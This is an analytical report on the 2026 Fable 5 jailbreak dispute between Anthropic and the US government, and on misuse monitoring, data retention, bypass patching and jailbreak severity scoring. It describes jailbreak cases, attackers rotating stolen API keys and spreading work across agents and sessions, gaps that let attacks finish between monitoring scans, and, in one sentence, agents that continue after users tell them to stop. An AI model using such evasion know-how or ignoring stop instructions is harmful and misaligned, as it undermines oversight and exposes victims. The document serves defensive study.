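The administration judged the same finding by the capabilities it might expose. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, described it as a bypass of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. His argument would be sound if the technique gave users Mythos's full abilities, but the published accounts of Amazon's report don't show that it did.

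### What outside experts made of it

Moussouris does not think the finding was a bypass. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she calls it "the model working as intended" for cyber defence and says that Anthropic is not paying her. In her own post, she argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block it, but this also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so she was right at least about the trade-off.

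Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report and has long experience with the disclosure of software flaws. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she opposes export controls on such models in general, so a second reviewer with different views would have been useful.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. The letter is therefore evidence of what the signatories thought of the models, but not of what the bypass could do.

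It also conflicts with Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and an administration official gave Axios much the same reason for not treating other companies' models as national security threats. The company and the government agreed that Mythos had exceptional abilities but disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had reached any of them through Fable.

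Test results from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could have helped to settle this, but CAISI does not appear to have released them. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new classifier was added and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so a favourable verdict on the original safeguards would be awkward for the officials who had ordered the shutdown. But only Anthropic's account of the verdict is public, and even if it is accurate, safeguards that are very strong overall can still have a gap that someone should close.

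### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

On June 13, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", as quoted by Business Recorder. He said officials had "reluctantly" issued the export control as a result and hoped to lift it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside the government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

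In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an anonymous source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's initial position was that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. Another anonymous source, close to Anthropic, said the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

The two sides agree on more than these statements suggest. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable before the order arrived, and it publicly called the finding minor. It could hardly have produced a proper fix that Friday, whether it had 90 minutes or, as the Wall Street Journal's sources said, nearly 24 hours of discussions with officials. The new classifier was ready only by the end of June, after more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. In practice, Anthropic could either suspend Fable while it investigated or leave it online.

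A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A voluntary pause of a few days would have hurt Anthropic much less than the shutdown did, though the company could not have known that on Friday morning. The pause could also have left Mythos 5 running for Glasswing partners, who did not need a bypass.

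Anthropic objected to withdrawing the model on principle, arguing that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would halt across the industry. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged that risk at launch, but the same complaint would apply to every developer with a public model. In June 2026, neither the industry nor the government had an agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before a model is withdrawn.

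There was also no settled procedure for deciding. An executive order of June 2 had created a way for developers and the government to collaborate on new models, but Mayer Brown describes it as voluntary. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" that order, while Anthropic said it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable. Even if it did, approval before release does not determine what a company should do when someone finds a flaw two days later. Anthropic said it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is set out in law and based on technical facts.

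### The suspected Chinese access

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor that the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The report relies on one unnamed source and does not establish which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House found out.

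An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the export controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. The reply disputes the explanation for the order but does not directly address whether someone had access. Financial Express later described the suspicion as being about the use of Amazon's bypass, but Semafor's report is about access to Mythos and does not make that claim.

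Officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon tested Fable. The White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had cut it off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had already approved. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Some press accounts identified the telecommunications company as a South Korean firm, which denied any link to China. It is unclear whether Semafor's source meant the same case.

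If these worries strongly influenced the order, they would help explain why it covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards, and why it depended on nationality. The bypass does not explain either feature. In that case, Amazon's report may have prompted a step that some officials already wanted to take.

### What Amazon's position contributed

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, hosted Claude on its cloud, and was one of Glasswing's launch partners. No published account says that Amazon's researchers needed these ties to get past Fable's safeguards. The model was on general release, and Fortune (2026) cites media reports that the researchers tested it after it came out.

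If Moussouris's description is complete, the researchers needed privileged access for one part of their work, the comparison with Mythos. The public could not use Mythos, so the researchers must have relied on Amazon's access as a partner. The comparison could have helped them judge what Fable was supposed to withhold, but there is no evidence that it helped them find the bypass.

Amazon's standing seems to have mattered mainly because the company could reach the government directly. Other people were claiming to have broken Fable's safeguards at the same time. ITmedia's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) relays a June 11 report, two days after the release, that a researcher using the name Pliny the Liberator had got past them and obtained information about exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not mention this researcher in its statement the next day. It said the potential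 jailbreaks disclosed to the company had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos, which is close to what it said about Amazon's bypass.

Pliny's public claim was at least as alarming as Amazon's, but it does not appear in the published accounts of the government's decision. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon may have documented its finding better, and no independent expert appears to have confirmed Pliny's. Still, Jassy could speak to the Treasury Secretary on the day he raised the matter, which few independent researchers could do.

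Amazon's stake in Anthropic may also have made the warning more credible, since Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Fortune notes that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Amazon has not explained its reasons, but Fortune's charitable reading is that the finding unnerved the company. Kahn adds that it is unclear why Amazon tested Fable and when it first told Anthropic. Anthropic had at most two days, between the release and Jassy's conversation with Bessent, to examine the finding and agree on a response.

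### What remains unpublished

Amazon has not released its report, and Moussouris believed when she wrote her post that she was the only outside expert who had read it. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published its own technical assessment. Outsiders also have not seen the evidence behind the suspected Chinese access, and they don't know which other companies called officials or what those companies had found.

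There is good reason to withhold a working bypass, but Amazon or CAISI could still publish how difficult each flaw was to find, how often Fable found it with the bypass, and how often Mythos found it without one. If Fable found only flaws that weaker models also find, even though the test included harder ones, Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow would be more convincing.

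## Monitoring privileged accounts

Developers deliberately turn off most blocking for many privileged accounts, so they have to find misuse by examining what those accounts have done. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, for instance, the safeguards for Red Team Access never stopped the model.

Blocking an attack also leaves evidence of it. Fifty blocked attacks would make an ordinary account stand out, but the same attempts under Red Team Access would trigger no blocks and look much like the work Anthropic had approved. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, it paired the model's permissive behaviour with stronger verification, account-level controls and monitoring for misuse.

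Vetting cannot replace this monitoring, because some attackers have genuine professional credentials. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. A record of reporting flaws can qualify an individual researcher for Defense Access.

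### From a log entry to an investigation

Suppose the security engineer from the first example has Red Team Access through her company, and a thief has copied the company's API key. The thief's requests go into the same log as hers, which normally contains the prompts and the model's responses. OpenAI keeps its default API logs for up to 30 days and includes its classifiers' outputs in them, according to documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs. Those outputs are useful for monitoring privileged accounts because a developer can keep scoring requests that it no longer blocks.

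Automated systems can check each conversation separately. They might detect a request for ransomware, which is suspicious whoever sends it. But if someone who has stolen a security engineer's account asks for an exploit for a web server, the conversation will look like the engineer's normal work.

Monitoring can also compare conversations across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that search a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also covers repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop. A sudden change in a user's targets or working hours might indicate stolen credentials,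 but neither company has published its exact criteria.

Reviewing a single conversation may not be enough to detect misuse. In one case from the threat report, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its lead AI agent divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved target lists and stolen login details between sessions. A reviewer who saw only one of these tasks, such as listing the machines on a network, could easily mistake it for routine administration.

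After automated systems flag an account, a person may review it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. They also follow leads from partners and public sources. When Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June, it promised to log employees' access to the retained data, according to a passage a commenter quoted in the online thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

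Human review matters because most flagged accounts may be innocent. In an invented example, a monitor covers 10,000 accounts, 15 of them hostile, and flags 80% of the hostile accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 12 hostile accounts and about 100 honest ones, so roughly one flag in nine is correct. Honest penetration testers behave much like intruders, so the monitor could wrongly flag a far larger share of them. If it flagged 10% of the honest accounts, or about 1,000, only about one flag in 84 would be correct, and automatic bans would shut out many more defenders than attackers.

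### Warnings, restrictions and bans

Neither company appears to publish a fixed sequence of penalties, but both have options short of a ban. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts whose holders do not provide it. It can also move customers to a narrower tier or withdraw their access. OpenAI lets customers appeal enforcement decisions by sharing records from their own systems.

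The right response to misuse depends on who is responsible. If a thief has an engineer's key, the developer should cancel the key and warn her company. Suspending the company's access would also stop the thief, but its security team would lose the model while dealing with an intrusion. If the company is a front for criminals, a warning would only give them time to finish or hide the evidence.

Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a group that has spare accounts. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. Privileged accounts should be harder to replace, because each replacement requires a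 new application and possibly a new identity.

### Review after the answer has gone out

A classifier can block an exploit before the user receives it. A later review can stop the user's next request, but the user already has the exploit. Later review therefore works best against long operations, where cutting off access early prevents most of the harm.

Some attacks can finish between daily checks. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If monitoring ran once a day, an attack of that length starting at a random time would finish before the next check in seven cases out of eight. Hourly checks could raise an alarm during the attack, but someone would still have to respond in time.

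Unlike blocking, later review doesn't interrupt honest users, and it can take account of events that happen after the request. If the engineer's company discovers the theft weeks later, investigators can search the logs for the thief's targets and warn them.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer has no stored conversations to search or compare. A thief could spread an attack over many sessions, and the only record might be in the victim's own systems.

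Customers have good reasons to want this arrangement anyway. Banks hold confidential market information, law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain staff may read. A company that lets another supplier store such data may have to notify its clients and change its contracts. In the thread about Anthropic's rule, one commenter pointed out that traffic from a coding agent can amount to a customer's entire codebase. A red team's logs could also list unfixed flaws in its own systems, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the developer's storage.

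Many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule still applies to every Fable and Mythos model, and Anthropic may keep data longer for a safety investigation or a legal obligation. The rule does not cover Opus, but Help Net Security reports that the Cyber Verification Program requires data retention so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. An ordinary customer may therefore be able to use Opus with zero data retention, but would normally have to give this up to get fewer blocks through the program.

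As a temporary exception, Anthropic was still offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their own internal applications in late November. It can withdraw the offer from a customer, for example after misuse. Until a permanent solution became available, organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention could also join the Cyber Verification Program and keep it.

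This exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for retention. The company argues that it cannot reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse by checking each interaction and then discarding it. Under the exception, a customer with Red Team Access could have few real-time blocks and no stored history. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many customers are in this position. These customers are probably well-known organisations, but the threat report shows that attackers steal such customers' keys.

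### Logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's permanent solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it launched as a public beta on November 23, 2026. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which performs what the company calls occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. Anthropic has not said how often the scans run, and if an attack can succeed in three hours, it could finish between them.

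When the software finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case". *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) lists a case's contents as the type of harm, the case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI announced its equivalent, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The table compares the arrangements.

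| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations? | Does software look for patterns across them? | What can the developer's staff see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic | Yes | Conversations, with their access logged |
| Anthropic, temporary exception | Nobody at Anthropic | No | No stored conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | An alert and other monitoring data, but no conversations |
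| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | Yes | The category and severity of an alert |

Both systems make it possible to search for patterns, which zero data retention otherwise prevents. This greatly helps a customer whose key has been stolen. The customer's own team is well placed to recognise activity that none of its staff carried out, and it can read confidential material that it would never show to Anthropic.

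They offer less protection against the customer's own security staff. In a small penetration testing firm, the only people who can judge a flagged transcript may be the people whose requests caused the flag. A dishonest team could report a false alarm, and Anthropic could not check the transcript. Anthropic could still close the account based on its own alert, but the alert contains so little detail that Anthropic would risk cutting off an honest firm. For its highest tiers, a developer could reduce this problem by requiring someone outside the approved team to review flagged transcripts, or by making their disclosure a condition of keeping access.

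Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the beta covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Customers also cannot directly read the encrypted safety records in their own storage, so a reviewer may need to match the transcript identifiers with the company's other logs.

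Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes how eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months on questions such as who holds the keys and when a person may look at the data. A small security firm with the same access as a large bank may not have the bank's teams to review alerts around the clock, so an alert that arrives on Saturday could go unread until Monday.

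OpenAI requires some customers with privileged access to use its system, Private Safety Processing. In April, it warned that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits for customers with zero data retention. Approval for Daybreak, its current programme, does not include zero data retention. Under the terms in force at the end of November, a customer with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. This is stricter than Anthropic's temporary exception because the customer cannot use OpenAI's most capable cyber model without some monitoring across conversations.

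OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model processes them. Any check for misuse would then have to run inside the protected system, and OpenAI's staff would depend entirely on that system's signals to detect misuse.

### Models on another company's cloud

A developer may have less direct information about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers reach its model through another company's platform, such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. OpenAI gave this as a particular reason for limiting permissive models in April. An investigation may need both the cloud company's knowledge of who pays for the account and the developer's knowledge of what misuse of its model looks like.

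Anthropic has the cloud company run the monitoring. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Amazon does this for Bedrock and Google does it for the deployments it manages, and that all the data stays inside their systems. The cloud companies' staff cannot read the conversations either. Microsoft's Foundry platform did not yet support the system at launch. Approved security teams could already use Claude there, so they had to rely on Anthropic's ordinary retention or the temporary exception.

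This removes much of the blind spot within one cloud, but a customer can use several clouds and several developers' models. A hacktivist in the threat report compared findings from different AI models, and the operators of a network of fraudulent dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for the rest of the work. Each developer saw only its own part of the activity. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with the other developers, and such sharing is currently the main way to combine what each developer sees.

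### Shared accounts and stolen keys

Even a complete log may not identify the person who sent a request. When people sign in to OpenAI's Codex through ChatGPT, an administrator can limit Daybreak to particular users or groups, but software that uses the API authenticates with a project's key. If ten engineers share that project, the key alone does not show which of them asked for an exploit. Their company needs its own record of who used the key and when, and the AI developer may have to ask for it.

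A stolen key makes this worse because the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. One of the ShinyHunters attackers used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The campaign gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

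OpenAI makes this harder for users of GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from approved internet addresses. A thief who copied the key to another computer would get no answers. This restriction would not stop an intruder who could send requests from inside the customer's network, as some of the attackers in the threat report might have been able to do.

Monitoring for harmful requests can miss an intruder who uses the model only for harmless tasks, as one group reportedly did with Mythos Preview in April. To catch such an intruder, a developer also has to look for unfamiliar devices, locations and working patterns.

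### The September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's threat report is the most detailed public account of what its monitoring has caught. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, propaganda, fraud and attempts to develop weapons. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one misuse case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

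The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers without permission. The company in this case appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese developer that tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu's employees gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

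The Zhipu case is good evidence that strong safeguards can drive attackers to other models. We can learn little from it about privileged accounts, because Zhipu was trying to use the public model with its blocks in place. Anthropic attributes the absence of other cases partly to the safeguards that reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That explanation fits Fable better than Mythos, whose approved users face fewer blocks.

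The absence of Mythos cases is mildly reassuring about vetted users, since Anthropic watches these models closely and had found no malicious use. But there was little time for any to occur, as Mythos Preview went to its first partners in April and Fable 5 was on general release for only about two of the nine months. The report also describes its cases as the most notable and novel, so it is not a complete count.

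Vetted users could have misused other models even if no one misused Mythos. Until October, the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, two of the model families that attackers used. The report does not appear to separate accounts with this access from ordinary ones. It also leaves out unauthorised use without a malicious purpose, such as the April access to Mythos Preview.

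Most importantly, detected cases cannot reveal how many others went undetected. If monitoring catches each case independently with probability *p*, the chance of catching none of *n* cases is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If there were three cases of misuse and monitoring had a 50% chance of catching each, the company would find nothing 12.5% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would find nothing 73% of the time. A report of no cases could therefore mean that misuse is rare or that monitoring is poor.

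The report shows that Anthropic's systems miss some operations at first. The company discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. The report also describes strong demand for restricted models. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a pre-release Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes and failed, but Anthropic says others are also trying to gain access through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

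A developer could measure its detection rate by having testers misuse approved accounts in a controlled environment, without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 15 of 20 simulated thefts, outsiders could judge roughly how much to trust a report that it had found no real ones. Time to detection would be just as useful, because an alert after three weeks does much less good than one after an hour. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a test for privileged accounts.

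OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of misuse by its vetted users. Its Daybreak terms prohibit unauthorised testing and resale, but do not include the number of approved accounts the company has investigated, restricted or closed.

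## Patching a reported bypass

Closing a hostile account stops one user, but anyone who learns a bypass of a public model's safeguards can use it from a new account until the developer changes the safeguards. No developer expects to finish patching bypasses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, according to which no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof implies that some bypass always exists, but not that anyone can find it easily, so patching reported ones is still worthwhile.

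### From report to release

Suppose the security engineer from the earlier examples notices that one way of phrasing her requests gets the public version of Fable to write exploits. She could report this to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic opened a channel there when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

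Anthropic has a separate scheme for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, researchers must apply to join, and payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

Next, the developer tries to reproduce the bypass. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so staff have to run the technique repeatedly to learn how often it works. They also need to try it on other forbidden tasks, since one success doesn't show how many kinds of task it works on. They then need to compare the output with what other models produce, as Anthropic did with eight other models for the exploit in Amazon's report.

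The developer then rates how serious the bypass is to decide how urgently to fix it. The usual fix is to retrain the classifier on examples of the bypass, along with similar harmless requests that it should still allow. Before releasing the new classifier, the developer needs to test how often it stops the technique and how many more harmless requests it blocks.

A fix for a hosted model is simpler to release than a fix for most software. When a company fixes a flaw in a program, every customer has to install the update, and some never do. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so a new classifier can apply to all users of the public version, starting with their next request.

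### The safety margin

A classifier estimates how suspicious a request looks, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks requests. Near that threshold, harmless and harmful requests look alike because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. A developer that wants to miss fewer harmful requests can lower the threshold so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests blocked by the lower threshold.

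Widening a classifier's margin also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. The change stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 3,500 more harmless ones, or almost 390 for each additional harmful request stopped. Widening the margin further would probably make this ratio even worse, because the last harmful request is likely to be the most ordinary-looking.

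Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but reaches only the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests beyond it. At the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor. A wide margin makes minor jailbreaks more likely because the classifier blocks more harmless behaviour that researchers can unlock. The number of reported bypasses is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier protects against serious harm.

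Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model before its suspension because it refused some prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%, so a score obtained that way would be a poor measure of Fable’s ability.

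Developers can narrow the margin again when their classifiers become more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a change, after which the biology classifier triggered on far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### The Fable 5 fix

After Amazon's bypass in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the researchers' report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic reports only that CAISI praised the safeguards in general.

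A 99% block rate alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But they would also produce about 99 blocks, which should make the account easy to notice. The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations.

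The fix made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the trade-off Katie Moussouris had warned about. Anthropic did not say how much more often.

Because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a programmer who sets off a false alarm still gets an answer. But in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 had found the same flaws as Fable and reproduced the same exploit. Even after the fix, someone who repeated Amazon's requests might still have received much the same output from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stopped it.

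That outcome would fit Anthropic's aim of protecting the skills that only its strongest model has. It would be less reassuring to an official who objected to any Claude model writing the exploit.

The patch may also make no difference in a tier with looser safeguards. A Mythos customer whose classifier already allows exploit development doesn't need a bypass to get an exploit. Patching Fable's public classifier would not stop that customer or a thief using the customer's account.

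In such a tier, the developer should check whether the technique also defeats the remaining blocks. Red Team Access, for example, still restricts ransomware deployment. If a bypass reported in Fable also defeated that restriction, Anthropic would need to patch the tier's classifier as well. Successfully testing the fix on the public version would not show that the tier had been patched.

### How much still got through

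In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports that automated attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 426 of 15,652 attempts, or 2.72%. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The success rate for cybersecurity requests was 0.28%.

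The first version of the study is dated June 16, so the Fable 5 tests appear to predate the new classifier and don't measure how much the patch helped. They do suggest that the original cyber safeguards were already much harder to get past than the average for all subjects, which fits Anthropic's decision to give them a wide margin.

The overall rate is low partly because Fable 5 often gave no answer. It responded to 56.1% of attempts, and just under 5% of those responses were harmful. Franco also did not have people check the AI judges' decisions on a large scale.

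Attacks on Fable 5.1, released in September, succeeded more often, at a rate of 8.19% overall and 1.17% for cybersecurity. Franco had switched to a different attacking model by then, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a developer can't assume that a new version is as resistant as the old one, and should retest every patched bypass before each release.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

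In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, the kind of common standard that had been missing in June. It had worked on the scale with its Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

The rating depends on four axes.

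| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other widely available tools or models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
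| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns hacking skill, so output that speeds up an expert scores higher than output that only helps a beginner. Ease of weaponisation, the third axis, concerns skill in using AI models. A jailbreak that is awkward to operate but produces expert work would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

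The scorer adds the four results to get an initial level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

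Judgement can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a jailbreak that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, one that the developer can't mitigate soon, and one that becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. This rule stops a developer from lowering an inconvenient total, but the developer can still assign low scores on the individual axes.

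### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021.

Two of Anthropic's three hypothetical cases take place that month. A jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can. The jailbreak is severe because it would give an attacker an otherwise unknown way into a vast number of systems. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

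A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and developers should recalculate old ones before relying on them. Measuring against current tools also helps developers decide what to fix first, because blocking something every attacker can already do achieves little.

But the method has a weakness when several developers have the same problem. Suppose five companies' models can all find a dangerous type of flaw after an easy jailbreak. Each company could point to the other four models as existing tools and score its own jailbreak zero, even though the five companies together have made the capability available to anyone. A body that rated all five together might reach a different conclusion.

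### Rating Amazon's finding

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models gives a rough score for Amazon's bypass on the first axis, capability gain. Those models matched what Fable had produced, so an attacker would have gained nothing beyond existing tools. The score would be zero, which would end the scoring and make the finding CJS-0.

This rating is an inference from Anthropic's results and covers only what the bypass produced in Amazon's tests. The technique could deserve a higher rating if it also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, but the published results do not show whether it does.

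The scale would therefore have helped both sides see in June which test to run, but they would still have needed to run it. Without the test result, David Sacks and Anthropic could each have filled in the first axis to match their own view.

### Techniques that only a few people know

The rule on confidential techniques is harder to defend. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. But trusted people do leak, as the Mistral and Sora cases show. If someone published a confidential jailbreak, its discoverability would jump from zero to the maximum before the developer had changed anything.

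Even a small risk of a leak adds up while the developer works on a fix. If the risk were 5% each month, it would be about 26% over six months. The number of people who know about the bypass also tends to grow. Within days of Amazon's discovery, employees of at least two companies and some government officials knew about the bypass, though perhaps not all of them knew the details.

The draft can also give the same technique two different scores. It gives a full score to a technique so easy to find that "it might as well be public", and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique can fit both descriptions, and in that case the reporter's silence offers little protection because someone else could find the technique independently.

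A simple improvement would be to calculate the level twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique had leaked. The developer could use the first result to decide whether to act that night and the second to set a deadline for the fix. Anthropic's rules already allow a higher final level, since their list of reasons for raising the level is open-ended.

### Other scales

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum was taking comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

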